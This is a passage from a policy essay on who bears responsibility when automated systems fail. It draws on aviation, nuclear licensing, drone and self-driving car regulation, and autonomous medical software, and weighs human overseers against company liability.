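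The public suspected the pilots at first, but in 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a fraud charge. Prosecutors charged only one individual, a Boeing technical pilot, and a jury acquitted him. It was easier to hold Boeing responsible because investigators had the flight recorders and the authority to question the manufacturer about its assumptions, while a customer who is refused a loan has no such evidence or authority.

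### Investigation and just culture

In December 1974, a TWA jet approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had made the same mistake about six weeks earlier and survived. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed to pass the warning on to other airlines.

The United States set up such a system in 1976. Pilots and controllers report mistakes and near misses to NASA, which removes their names, instead of to the FAA, which could punish them. If the FAA later learns of a violation another way, it waives the penalty as long as the person reported it to NASA within ten days and did not break the rule deliberately. The waiver does not cover crimes or accidents.

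EU law calls the principle behind such schemes *just culture*. Front-line staff should not be punished for acts or omissions that are "commensurate with their experience and training", but gross negligence and wilful violations remain punishable. This is close to asking whether most competent people would have done better in the same position. It would protect an overseer who missed a two-second alert, but probably not one who was watching a television show.

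Aviation also separates finding the cause of an accident from deciding who should pay or go to prison. Under international rules, investigators work to prevent future accidents and do not apportion blame. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board has no power to punish anyone, and lawyers may not use its conclusions in a civil trial for damages. Courts can still hear the case on other evidence.

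One drawback of this separation is that the man in the garden may want someone to admit fault, and the overseer's confidential report to a safety agency doesn't give him that. The separation is still better for people under later drone flights. If the overseer misses an alert and nobody gets hurt, she may be the only person who knows. Her report would be strong evidence that two seconds is too short, but she has good reason to keep quiet if she expects to lose her job.

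### Who is responsible for a nuclear plant

Nuclear treaties use "operator" for the company that runs a plant, but people inside the plant use it for the person at the controls, so I will call the company the *licensee*. The international Convention on Nuclear Safety gives the licensee prime responsibility for safety, and the licensee cannot transfer that responsibility to a supplier by contract.

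The main nuclear liability treaties go further and make the licensee alone liable to victims, whether or not it was at fault, even if a supplier's faulty valve or an employee's mistake caused the accident. The United States gets a similar result by requiring plant owners to carry insurance that covers whoever turns out to be liable. A farmer with contaminated land therefore does not have to prove which person in the control room made the mistake. These rules do not settle who deserves blame, but they remove one reason to find out.

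In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses each person at the controls of a nuclear reactor after a written examination and an operating test, usually on a simulator of their own plant. The licence lasts six years. Operators must work a minimum number of shifts every quarter to keep it active, and they take another operating test every year. A plant with one running reactor needs at least four licensed people on shift, two of them senior operators.

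A nuclear licensee may depart from the conditions of its licence in an emergency if this is immediately necessary to protect the public, but only with the approval of a licensed senior operator. Aviation and nuclear power both let a trained person on the spot break the rules in an emergency. A company that trusts its drone overseer to save lives but disciplines her for any unauthorised landing denies her that authority.

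### Designing the control room around its crew

After Three Mile Island, the NRC required licensees to review their control rooms for designs that made mistakes more likely. Its guidance for new plants has twelve parts. Well before drawing any screens, designers study earlier accidents, decide which functions to give to people and which to machines, and work out what each task requires. Later they put crews into a realistic simulator, run accident scenarios, and check whether the people and the equipment work together. Monitoring continues after the plant opens.

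In a similar review of the drone company, reviewers would first ask why it relies on a person to watch for people in gardens. If the company had a good answer, it would then have to test ordinary overseers during a normal shift, with a man under a blanket appearing at some point in the fifth hour, and count how many stopped the drone's descent.

Nuclear designers also avoid relying on quick human reactions. When temperature, pressure or another measurement crosses a set limit, the protection system shuts the reactor down automatically. British regulators expect new designs to need no human action for about the first thirty minutes after a fault. This gives the crew time to work out what has gone wrong before safety depends on their decisions.

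Analysts put numbers on the value of this time. In a 1983 handbook for the NRC, Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann estimated how likely a control-room crew is to have failed to diagnose an abnormal event:

| Time since the warning | Chance that the crew has not yet diagnosed the event |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | Certain |
| 10 minutes | 1 in 10 |
| 20 minutes | 1 in 100 |
| 30 minutes | 1 in 1,000 |

These figures rest largely on expert judgement, and recognising a person on a screen is much easier than diagnosing a leaking reactor. Still, an analyst using them would assume that a trained crew would fail to diagnose the problem in one minute. A company that gives its overseer two seconds needs strong evidence that her task is simple enough to do in that time.

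### Remove the hazard first and rely on vigilance last

Safety engineers rank safeguards by preference. The details vary, but the first choice is to remove the hazard by design. If that is impossible or far too costly, engineers add guards that work automatically. Warnings, procedures and training come last because they depend on someone noticing and doing the right thing each time.

For drone 14, the choices might look like this:

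1. *Remove the hazard.* The drone stays thirty metres up and lowers the parcel on a cable, so its rotors never come near anyone.
2. *Guard against it.* A heat sensor, independent of the camera software, blocks the descent if it detects a warm body.
3. *Rely on vigilance.* The overseer gets an alert and a hold button.

Kroll and colleagues favour systems without points of hazard and argue that AI research pays too little attention to safety at this level.

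An example with invented numbers shows why the order matters. Suppose the company makes 100,000 descents a year, and in ten of them the software fails to see a person underneath. An overseer who notices 60 per cent of these cases, about as good as the people in Yan's experiment, misses four a year. One who does only as well as Anthropic's testers, who stopped 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands, misses between eight and nine. A heat sensor that catches 95 per cent misses one every two years. With both the sensor and the better overseer, one case is missed every five years.

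That last figure is right only if she is just as good at spotting the people the sensor misses. She may be much worse, since a thick blanket can hide a man from both the heat sensor and her.

A human overseer may be a sufficient safeguard for slow decisions with small, reversible consequences, such as which parcels to load first. For anything that can kill, aviation and nuclear power treat human vigilance as one layer of protection and ask designers to justify every point at which safety depends on it. The practice is not perfect, as MCAS shows, but Boeing departed from its logic when it let passengers' safety depend on one sensor and a quick reaction from the pilots.

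People are still needed under this order of preference. After the 2011 earthquake in Japan, the running reactors at Fukushima Daiichi shut themselves down as designed. The tsunami then knocked out most of the plant's power, and workers collected car batteries to get instruments working again, which no automatic system could have done. People are often at their best when events go beyond what the designers planned for, so a company can have good reason to employ them without relying on them to catch a routine error in two seconds.

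The ranking also suggests that an inquiry should examine the overseer's conduct last, after the provider's and deployer's choices that determined how much depended on her. Only the provider can fit a cable or a second sensor, and the deployer decides whether to buy it and how many drones each person watches. Article 9 of the EU's AI Act sets a similar order. Providers of high-risk systems must first eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, then control what remains, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. Once that duty applies, a provider should find it hard to defend offering human oversight as a substitute for a feasible design fix.

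### Drones without a pilot

As automation leaves less for the person at the controls to do, regulators have to decide who should take over that person's duties. The FAA's proposed Part 108, which covers drones flown beyond the pilot's line of sight, would move many of those duties to the operating company.

The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* describes two jobs that companies with larger and riskier operations would have to fill. An *operations supervisor* would be responsible for overall safety and security, including staff training. *Flight coordinators* would watch the flights and intervene if necessary. Neither would need an FAA pilot's certificate. The FAA would decide case by case whether to approve flying several drones at once. The company itself would need a permit or, for higher-risk operations, a certificate that requires a safety management system.

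The coordinator would have little control over the aircraft. DroneXL's *New FAA Drone Rules Part 108 Explained* (2025) reports that the proposal bans joysticks and other manual controls and allows only simple commands, such as a change of height, speed or heading. A coordinator would need five hours' experience with that aircraft model in the past year. If the manufacturer's instructions do not call for a coordinator and the FAA accepts this, nobody would have to watch the flight.

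In one respect this improves on the pilot model. The company chooses the fleet, the routes and the staffing, so it makes sense to give it the main duties. A coordinator who cannot steer a drone also has a good defense if she is blamed for not steering it away. But DroneXL also reports that the proposal describes the operations supervisor in nearly the words of the old pilot rule, as directly responsible for all the company's drones and the final authority over them. A captain has that position for one aircraft and is on board. A supervisor with two hundred drones in the air would need the power to ground the fleet without the sales department's approval. Otherwise the rule could just make the supervisor a moral crumple zone.

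The reporting duties look incomplete too. According to the FAA, companies would have to report unplanned landings, loss of control, and any operation that causes more than $500 of property damage. They would also have to record the staff assigned to each flight. Suppose drone 14 makes a planned descent, fails to detect the man and misses him by a metre. Nothing on the published list clearly requires the company to report this, even though the near miss is a valuable warning. If a drone later hit someone, however, the staffing record would make it easy to identify the coordinator.

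Drone operators and industry groups who want more human control opposed the limits on manual flying, according to DLA Piper (2025), a law firm that reviewed the public comments. The University of Notre Dame's *Building the Bridge to the Autonomous Sky* describes a drone that flies a set grid over a wildfire by itself while a person changes its task in response to the crew on the ground. The objection is persuasive for firefighting, where the human has information that the drone lacks. It is weaker for parcel delivery, because a coordinator who has hardly ever flown by hand is unlikely to rescue a delivery by taking manual control.

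Part 108 would also place a new burden on people outside the company. Ryan reported that pilots of crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position would have to give way to drones in some areas. Drones broadcast an identification signal, but DroneXL points out that crewed aircraft cannot receive it. A pilot could therefore be at fault for failing to avoid a small drone that does not appear on any cockpit display.

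The final text may differ. The law requires the FAA to issue it by 7 December 2026, and a federal office that reviews regulations has had it since 10 July. The FAA reopened public comments on the right-of-way provisions in January. Ryan adds that government auditors have since found gaps in the FAA's plans for preventing collisions between drones and crewed aircraft.

### One pilot in the cruise

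Europe has been more cautious about removing pilots from the cockpit. Manufacturers want to let one pilot rest while the other flies alone during the cruise, the long and usually quiet middle of a flight. Researchers commissioned by EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, could not sufficiently demonstrate that, with current cockpits, this would be as safe as having two pilots at the controls.

Many of the reasons concern the human body. The pilot on duty may fall ill or doze off with no one there to notice. A pilot woken to take over in an emergency will be groggy at first. Toilet breaks also become a safety issue. And each pilot normally checks what the other does, so removing one also removes a safeguard against the other's mistakes.

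EASA has moved its decision on smaller crews from 2027 to 2030, according to *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* (Goytia, 2025). In the meantime, it wants new cockpit technology, such as monitoring of the pilots' alertness, to be proven on flights with two pilots. This is sensible because the agency can learn how the technology behaves while a second person is still there if it fails. It also puts the burden of proof on those who want to remove a pilot. A software company that replaces human reviewers before checking the error rate puts that burden on those who want to keep the reviewers.

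Permission can also be temporary. In September 2026 the FAA withdrew its authorisation for some Cessna Citation jets to fly with a single pilot, citing safety concerns and "widespread noncompliance" with the earlier rules (Godlewski, 2026, *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization*).

EASA is writing rules for AI. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the agency's first proposal, from November 2025, covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them, and that the agency was still working through the public comments in September 2026. A second proposal will apply the general standards to particular parts of aviation. In June the agency extended its technical guidance to advanced automation, including operations in which the human is remote or absent. The makers of a cockpit assistant shown at EASA's conference said that the pilot "remains the decision-maker",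 but that can't be true of an aircraft with no pilot, so responsibility will have to rest with whoever certified, operates and maintains it.

### Reactors that need less from their operators

The AP1000, a newer reactor design with two units running at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, can cool itself for 72 hours without operator action or outside power after the accidents it was designed to handle. Water flows down from tanks by gravity, and natural circulation carries heat away. This is more useful than a better alarm because operators don't have to make a quick and correct decision.

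Designers have used such features to argue for smaller crews. In 2021 the NRC accepted a plan from NuScale for three licensed operators to run up to twelve small reactors from one control room. The staffing resembles one overseer with twenty drones, but NuScale had to show that its reactors could shut down and cool themselves without the operators, and it tested crews on a simulator to see whether they could manage the workload.

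The NRC took the idea further in Part 53, a framework for advanced reactors that it proposed in October 2024. The proposal distinguishes plants that depend on human action to deal with accidents from plants that do not. To qualify for the second class, an applicant must show, among other things, that the plant stays within radiation limits without human action. Operators there could work under a general licence. The company would train and test them under an NRC-approved programme, and the NRC would no longer examine each person. Someone qualified would still have to be responsible for the plant at all times.

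Both the drone and the reactor proposals lower the requirements for individual operators, but the reactor proposal states what evidence would justify this. The applicant qualifies for simpler licensing by proving that human error cannot compromise safety. Regulators could treat AI in the same way. A bank might be allowed to use less qualified reviewers if it showed that its lending system stayed within agreed error rates without their help. A bank that relied on reviewers to catch the system's mistakes would have to train and test them properly.

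### Where the comparison breaks down

An airliner's designers know a great deal about how it will behave. It carries out a limited set of tasks, engineers can test its equipment against written requirements, and the manufacturer needs approval for major design changes. A general-purpose AI agent may receive any instruction a user can type, and its provider may update the model overnight. The overseer's experience with the earlier version can then mislead her about how the updated model will behave.

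The United States has only a few thousand licensed reactor operators, and each plant can afford a simulator, whereas banks, hospitals and shops employ far more people who check software as a small part of another job. Pilots also share the danger with their passengers, while a loan officer loses nothing when an applicant is wrongly refused. Because aviation and nuclear power use many safeguards together, we cannot tell from their safety records how much each one contributes.

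Regulators could still copy several of the conditions:

| Condition | What many AI systems lack | What regulators could require |
|---|---|---|
| Known behaviour | A stable version and a limited range of uses | Limits on use, and new tests after significant updates |
| Incident reports | A shared record of near misses | Near-miss reports, with protection for overseers who admit mistakes |
| Independent investigation | A permanent body outside the company | Investigators with access to logs, models and staff |
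| Practised operators | Regular experience of the system's failures | Tests with planted errors, and limits on workload |

The first condition is the hardest to meet for general-purpose agents. It is easier to meet for narrower systems, because a regulator can require a drone to fly only in the weather and districts, and with the software version, that its makers have tested. An agent with access to a company's email and bank account has no such clear limits, though its owner can restrict what it may spend, send or delete.

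Incident reporting would be much easier to introduce, because it does not depend on understanding how a neural network reaches its conclusions. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents once the relevant rules apply, but a near miss usually does not count as one. The Act also protects whistleblowers who report violations of it, but it does not promise leniency to an overseer who reports her own mistake. A just-culture rule could add that promise.

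People can also practice without a simulator. Airports insert false images of weapons into baggage screeners' X-ray pictures, then tell the screeners whether they caught a test image. The tests give screeners regular experience of something they would otherwise almost never see, and show managers how often screeners miss it. A bank could plant a few files with obvious errors among the ninety that a loan officer reviews each day. If most of its officers missed them, the bank would know that the workload was at fault before a customer like Marta did.

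## Road vehicles and medicine: when responsibility passes from the user to a company

Some carmakers and medical software companies now want their systems to work without a human overseer. When a car drives itself while its owner reads, or software diagnoses a patient without a doctor checking the result, someone else has to answer for the mistakes, and the obvious candidate is the company that made the system.

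### Who has to watch the road

SAE International, an association of engineers, divides driving automation into six levels, which regulators in many countries use. Responsibility depends mostly on who has to watch the road and who has to act when the software can't handle a situation.

| Level | What the car does | Who watches the road | Who acts if the software can't cope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or brakes briefly | Driver | Driver |
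| 1 | Steers or controls its speed | Driver | Driver |
| 2 | Steers and controls its speed | Driver | Driver |
| 3 | Drives itself in limited conditions | The car | A person, when the car asks |
| 4 | Drives itself in limited conditions | The car | The car, by stopping safely |
| 5 | Drives itself wherever a person could | The car | The car, by stopping safely |

At Level 2 the driver is a human-on-the-loop for the whole journey, as McGee was with Autopilot. At Level 3 the driver may look away but has to be ready to take over. Driverless taxis are at Level 4, where nobody in the car needs to be ready to take over.

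A system's automation level depends on what the maker designed it to do, so a company can't lower the level by paying someone to sit in the car and watch. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (California DMV, 2026) spelled this out in draft rules in January. It also proposed judging a system's level from any relevant evidence, including demonstrations and media reports.

British law doesn't use the levels, but its main distinction is nearly the same. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a car passes the "self-driving test" only if it can travel safely and legally while nobody monitors it "with a view to immediate intervention". A company therefore can't meet the test by promising that the user will pay attention, which is roughly what Uber relied on in Tempe. The government must also aim for authorised cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

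### One crash under the UK Act

Suppose the Act is fully in force and Priya's authorised car is driving itself along a main road. She is reading the news on its built-in screen when the car hits Tom, a cyclist, and breaks his leg.

1. *Find the company.* Every authorised car has an *authorised self-driving entity*, whose name appears on a public register. This company must keep the car up to the standard of the self-driving test, and it needs a good reputation and sound finances.
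2. *Check who was driving.* The car's records should show whether the self-driving feature was on. The authorisation lists the places and conditions in which the feature may drive.
3. *Look at Priya.* She is the *user-in-charge*, someone in a position to control the car who isn't controlling it. She commits no offence arising from the way the car drove. She would still commit one by being drunk or having no licence.
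4. *Look at the car.* The regulator imagines a human at the wheel and asks whether the same driving would have been an offence, without any evidence about that person's state of mind. If so, it can fine the company, order it to compensate Tom or prevent a repeat, or suspend the authorisation.
5. *Pay Tom.* The car's insurer compensates him and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer.
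6. *Find out why it happened.* Government inspectors look for the cause, as air accident investigators do, and do not assign blame.

The fourth step avoids Matthias's problem. The company is legally responsible for what the car did, so nobody has to show that an engineer could have foreseen this particular crash. The company is penalized but not found morally to blame, so a philosopher could still say that a responsibility gap remains, though Tom would probably mind it less.

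The Act's serious crimes concern information, and it does not make the company guilty of dangerous driving. A company commits an offence if it misleads the regulator about safety or withholds safety information it had to provide. If the missing information would have revealed a heightened risk of the kind of incident that then kills or seriously injures someone, the maximum sentence is 14 years in prison.

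The regulator may also require the company to nominate an individual who is responsible for that information. If the company withholds it, the nominee is guilty too, unless they can prove that they took all reasonable precautions. Nominees must consent to the role, but one who can't make the engineers hand over their data would be a moral crumple zone, as drivers can be, blamed for a failure they had little power to prevent.

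### Handing back control

Suppose the car meets roadworks it can't handle and signals Priya to take over. The Act calls this signal a *transition demand*. She must be able to notice it and have enough time to prepare, and the car must keep driving safely while she does. If she hasn't taken over by the end of that time, the car must alert her again and deal safely with the situation.

Her immunity ends with the transition period. If she is still reading when it ends, she is responsible as a driver for what happens next, unless the car fails to handle her lack of response safely, as it is required to. If she takes over in time but the car has already put her in an impossible position, she keeps her immunity as long as she then drives as a careful and competent driver would, so a company can't avoid responsibility by handing back control a second before the impact.

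However, the UK Parliament put part of the burden of proof on the person claiming immunity. She must generally prove that she was the user-in-charge and that the transition period had not ended. The evidence for both is in the car's data, which the company may control.

The Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025) notes that a UN regulation on automated lane keeping gives users at least ten seconds to take back control. The Act sets no fixed time, and a newer UN draft leaves each manufacturer to justify its own. The department expects users to stay awake and in the driver's seat, but not to keep their eyes on the road. Experiments can test whether ten seconds is enough for someone absorbed in a film.

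If Priya's car had no user-in-charge, a *licensed operator* would have to oversee the journey. The operator must detect and respond to problems such as a breakdown or a sick passenger, while the self-driving entity remains responsible for how the car drives. The self-driving entity can't be fined for a traffic infraction caused entirely by the operator's breach of its licensing duties, but if both contributed, both can face penalties.

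### Germany's technical supervisor

Germany has allowed driverless cars in approved areas since 2021, and a detailed ordinance followed in 2022. Its law requires a *technical supervisor*, a person who can switch off the self-driving function and approve manoeuvres from outside the car. The car must detect when it needs help and alert the supervisor, who does not have to watch it continuously.

Suppose a delivery van is blocking a driverless car's lane in Hamburg. The car stops safely, proposes crossing a solid line to get around the van, and sends the supervisor the data needed to judge the proposal. The supervisor approves. Before moving, the car must check the manoeuvre itself, and it must not proceed if doing so would endanger anyone. It detects no danger, pulls out and hits Tom.

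The car's *keeper*, usually the company that runs it, is liable to Tom even if it was not at fault. German law caps this liability at €10 million for deaths and injuries, twice the limit for ordinary cars. The compulsory insurance also covers the supervisor. If the supervisor approved the manoeuvre without looking at the pictures, Tom could sue them for negligence, and a prosecutor might charge them with negligently causing injury. The keeper's insurer could try to recover what it paid from the manufacturer if the car's own check was defective.

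If the car had hit Tom without signalling for help, the supervisor would normally have done nothing wrong, because they had not been prompted to make a decision, but the keeper would still have to pay.

The supervisor in Germany's approach has a much fairer job than the drone overseer, even though Germany puts a named person closer to the accident than Britain does. The supervisor decides what a stationary car should do after the car has reported the problem, and the car can block a dangerous instruction. The job would become unfair if the company assigned the supervisor so many cars that they had to approve each request in two seconds.

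Germany is stricter with the person in the driver's seat than Britain will be. Under rules from 2017, drivers may turn away from the road while the system drives, but must take over without delay if the system signals them to or if obvious circumstances show that it can no longer handle the situation. For example, a driver who looks up and sees the car heading for a flooded road must take over even if no alarm has sounded.

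### What applies in Britain now

Most of the British scheme is not yet in force. CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* gives the second half of 2027 as the expected date for full implementation. The government can't authorise any car until Parliament has approved a statement of safety principles, and consultation on the draft closed only in September 2026. Until the government authorises cars, nobody can claim the immunity of a user-in-charge.

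One part of the UK's self-driving regime has started. Companies have been able to apply for permits to run automated passenger services since 15 May, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026). A national agency grants the permits, but in London it needs the consent of Transport for London, the city's transport authority. Taxi licensing is poorly suited to vehicles with no driver, as Connick (2026) explains in *Automated passenger services permitting in London*, a letter from the Department for Transport.

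London's first robotaxi service did not use this route. *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) reports that Uber and the software company Wayve began carrying paying passengers on 3 September with a licensed driver in every car. The law treats the cars as ordinary private hire vehicles, so the driver must be ready to intervene and remains legally responsible for the whole journey, even when the software is driving. No operator in London had completed even the first stage of the new permit process.

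Keeping the driver may well be sensible while the companies gather evidence, but it gives the driver the same combination of duties that Vasquez had in Tempe. Passengers may think the car is driving itself, but the driver is still as legally responsible as the driver of an ordinary car.

### A traffic ticket for a company

In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a driverless Waymo taxi after an illegal U-turn but couldn't write a ticket because there was no driver to give it to. Since 1 July 2026, officers in the state can issue a notice to the manufacturer instead. The California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) gives the manufacturer 72 hours to pass the notice on to the department, or 24 hours if the officer thought the car's driving was dangerous. A manufacturer that misses the deadline may lose its permit.

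The memo mentions no fine. The department told reporters that it would investigate each notice and decide what the company had to fix, according to The Washington Times (2026). If the company can't fix the problem, the department may restrict, suspend or revoke its permit.

This could be more effective than a fine. A few hundred dollars would mean little to a company with thousands of cars, but a limit on where they can drive would matter a great deal. An illegal turn is also stronger evidence against a robotaxi than against a human driver, because it may reveal a fault in every car that runs the same software. But the notices only work if the department follows up, and a busy office could file a notice without acting on it, just as a careless reviewer can click "approve" without checking.

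The notices are part of a larger set of rules that the department adopted in April. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) describes two requirements directly relevant to responsibility. A company must submit a *safety case*, a document that explains how the vehicle works and gives evidence on at least 14 safety topics. It must also show that it can pay damages if a court orders it to. This second requirement matters because holding a company liable does little for Tom if the company has no money.

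### What remote assistants do

A driverless car may still depend on people far away. *Remote drivers* steer or brake the vehicle, while *remote assistants* only respond to its queries or suggest what to do. Brown (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Is Non-Negotiable*, describes Waymo's staff as remote assistants. An assistant might suggest that a car use the right-hand lane through roadworks, and the car then follows the suggestion using its own sensors.

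Waymo told a US senator in February 2026 that about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars. That is about 43 cars each, more than twice the overseer's twenty drones. The numbers aren't directly comparable, since an assistant waits for questions and doesn't have to notice trouble unprompted.

The Department for Transport says that remote assistance should not be critical to safety and that the driving system should keep final responsibility for how the vehicle drives. This principle is good but hard to follow. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped near a school bus and sent a remote assistant a query about whether the bus's warning signals were on. According to the NTSB's preliminary findings, the assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the bus. The assistant was not asked to steer, but the answer would have been critical to the safety of a child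 crossing the road.

The assistant contributed to that mistake and should have to explain it. But the company chose how to phrase the question, what the assistant could see, and whether a single answer was enough to make the car move. A safer design would keep the car stopped whenever its cameras disagreed with the assistant, much as a German car must refuse a dangerous manoeuvre.

Rules for this work are only beginning to appear. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announces licensing, permit and training standards for remote drivers and assistants. Companies must also answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds. In Britain, the Department for Transport has asked for evidence on assistants' training, their working hours and how many vehicles each may support. It expects some operators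 to hire other firms to do the work but says the licensed operator will keep ultimate legal responsibility. Otherwise, an operator could give the work to a contractor with few assets and let it take the blame.

### Software that advises a doctor

Medicine has no official equivalent of the driving levels, but it has a similar distinction between software that advises a clinician and software that decides alone.

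When software only advises, the clinician's duty stays much the same. Doctors must provide the care that a reasonably competent doctor in their field would, and following the software's advice is not in itself a defence. In England, a doctor is usually not negligent if a responsible body of doctors would have done the same and their view stands up to logical scrutiny.

Suppose the usual dose of a drug is 10 milligrams and the software recommends 30 for an unusual patient. If the doctor gives 10 and the patient dies because 30 was right, the doctor will probably win in court, having followed standard practice. If the doctor gives 30 and the patient dies because 10 was right, the doctor could be held liable. The legal scholars Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen pointed out in 2019 that the law therefore encourages doctors to use AI mainly to confirm what they would have done anyway.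 That limits the harm from bad advice, but wastes good advice when the software's recommendation is better than the doctor's own judgement.

The incentive could reverse once most specialists use a reliable program, because a doctor who ignores it may then fall below the standard of care. The mock jurors punished radiologists for disagreeing with AI, which suggests that courts may adopt this standard before textbooks do. The doctor could then become a liability sink, at fault both for following the software when it is wrong and for ignoring it when it is right.

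### Whether a clinician can check the reasoning

US law uses the clinician's ability to check a recommendation to decide which software needs regulating as a medical device. Since 2016, some advisory software has been exempt if it meets four conditions:

- it does not analyse medical images or signals, such as scans or heart traces;
- it displays or analyses medical information about a patient or about medicine in general;
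- it supports a health professional's decisions; and
- it lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

A program that suggests a drug could qualify if it shows the guideline, the patient's kidney results and the reasoning, but a program that gives only a risk score of 83 could not. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which enforces the rule, also counts urgency against a program, because a clinician with seconds to act has no time to review the suggestion. The FDA relaxed its guidance in January 2026, for instance by tolerating software that offers a single recommendation when only one is medically appropriate.

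The last condition resembles Sterz and colleagues' epistemic access, and it is a better test than whether a human is present. But it covers only what the software makes possible, not what clinicians do with it. A hospital could formally meet the condition but give its doctors only four minutes per patient, which leaves little time to check the software's output.

The exemption also gives developers a reason to describe their product as advice. If a doctor can review the reasoning, the developer may avoid FDA review and the doctor takes most of the legal risk. Otherwise, the developer has to prove that the product works.

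### The eye test whose maker accepted liability

In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system allowed to make a diagnostic decision without a clinician interpreting the result. It tests for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye that can cause blindness. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another test in a year.

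The developer, now called Digital Diagnostics, accepted liability for the software's diagnoses and took out malpractice insurance. Its founder, the eye specialist Michael Abràmoff, argued that a family doctor who can't read the photographs shouldn't be responsible for the software's reading of them. The American Medical Association similarly said in 2019 that developers of autonomous clinical AI were best placed to manage the liability and should accept it.

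This is about as clear a transfer of responsibility as one could hope for. The family doctor could do nothing more than sign off on the diagnosis, whereas the developer controls the software, has tested it, and can spread the cost of mistakes over every patient.

A company can accept liability for the diagnosis without having to pay for every missed case. In the trial that supported authorisation, the software detected the disease in about 87 per cent of the patients who had it. At that rate, if a clinic tests 100 people with the disease, about 13 will be wrongly told they do not have it. If the test performs as its maker promised, the test may not be defective and the maker may not be negligent, so some of those 13 may have no claim against anybody. They are in the same position as the people harmed when Himmelreich's careful managers took a reasonable risk.

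The clinic also remains responsible for testing the right patients, taking usable photographs and making sure that people with a positive result get an appointment. *Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) uses the term "accountability vacuum" for cases where nobody is clearly responsible for designing, buying, monitoring or correcting a clinical AI system. One of its cases is retinal screening in Thailand, where a different system, built by Google, rejected about a fifth of the photographs that nurses took, often because of poor lighting. A developer's promise to take responsibility for its system's diagnoses does not help patients who get no diagnosis because their photographs were rejected.

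Agyei separates legal liability from professional accountability, institutional governance and regulatory oversight, and proposes assigning duties for the whole life of a system, including duties covering how patients learn about errors and seek redress. The eye test shows why the separation is useful, because its maker settled legal liability by contract but people still had to handle the other three.

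### Prescriptions without a doctor

In January 2026 Utah let a company called Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. The state suspended some of its licensing rules for the trial. The software can renew about 190 common drugs for long-term conditions, but not controlled drugs such as strong painkillers. Doctronic obtained a malpractice policy that covers the software's decisions much as it would a doctor's.

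Doctors had to review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the software could act alone. Reviewing 250 renewals can't rule out rare errors. If the doctors found no serious mistakes, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. Over 100,000 renewals, that would be 1,200 serious mistakes. The real rate is probably much lower, because renewing a drug that a patient already takes is one of the easier decisions in medicine. Continuing to review a sample of renewals after the first 250 would show whether the rate is in fact lower.

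An insurer that expects to pay for the software's mistakes acts as a kind of overseer, because it has a reason to ask for test results, raise the price after errors and refuse to cover uses that look dangerous. But it is mainly concerned with claims, and an error that patients never discover costs it nothing. A policy also has limits and exclusions, so a state that relies on one should publish them.

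### Should the company be liable?

The argument for making the company liable rather than the user is that the company controls the design, sees the data from every vehicle or patient, and can insure against losses that would ruin an individual.

Control matters because making users pay for a fault they can't fix can remove the company's financial reason to fix it. Suppose a fault in a car's software will cause four serious injuries, each costing £1 million, and fixing it costs £3 million. A company that has to pay for all four injuries will save £1 million by fixing the fault. If users pay two-thirds of the cost of the injuries, roughly the share that the Benavides jury put on McGee, the company's bill for them falls to about £1.3 million, and leaving the fault alone becomes cheaper for the company.

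One objection is that users will take less care if someone else pays. This objection is weak where the company has told users not to watch the road, but stronger for things they still control, such as whether to clean the sensors or set off with a bald tyre. The UK Act deals with this by keeping separate duties for the user. If Priya sets off in a car that is obviously in a dangerous state and it kills someone, she can face life imprisonment. An insurer may also reduce what it pays her if she ignored a software update and was hurt as a result.

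Another objection is that people will argue about the handover. Priya is still immune if the car crashes 9.8 seconds after the alarm, but she may not be if it crashes after 10.2. She will say that the alarm came late, and the company will produce a log showing that it didn't. Independent access to the log would help, and so would keeping it long enough. The Department for Transport is considering 39 months, which covers the three years that people usually have to bring an injury claim, plus three months to retrieve the data. It would be fairer still to make the company prove when the alarm sounded, since it built the recorder. The best solution is a car that can always stop safely by itself, because then little depends on whether she took over in time.

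The most serious objection is that companies may stay just below the threshold. A carmaker that can build a Level 3 system can call it Level 2, tell the driver to keep watching and leave most of the liability with the driver. For years, Tesla sold a feature called "Full Self-Driving" that drivers had to supervise constantly. In January 2026 Mercedes-Benz, which had sold a Level 3 system, left it out of its revised S-Class and concentrated on a Level 2 system, reportedly because of weak demand and high costs. Liability is one of the costs, but this doesn't prove that it drove the decision.

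The better a Level 2 system is, the less its driver will notice, so the law could perversely leave the most responsibility with the drivers least able to exercise it. Regulators can reduce companies' temptation to blur the distinction between driver assistance and self-driving by enforcing it. Simmons & Simmons report that, from 7 January 2027, companies in Britain may not market a car as "self-driving" or "driverless" unless the government has listed or authorised it as such. California's proposal to judge a system's level from the evidence rather than the maker's label would also help.

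But it would help more to narrow the gap in responsibility between Level 2 and Level 3. If a company is responsible for everything at Level 3 and nothing at Level 2, it will work hard to stay at Level 2. It gains much less by staying there if it also has to pay its share of the damages when it sells a Level 2 system to drivers it knows aren't watching, as Tesla did in the Benavides case. Likewise, a medical developer would gain much less from labelling its software "for clinician review only" if it had to pay its share when no clinician has time to review the output.

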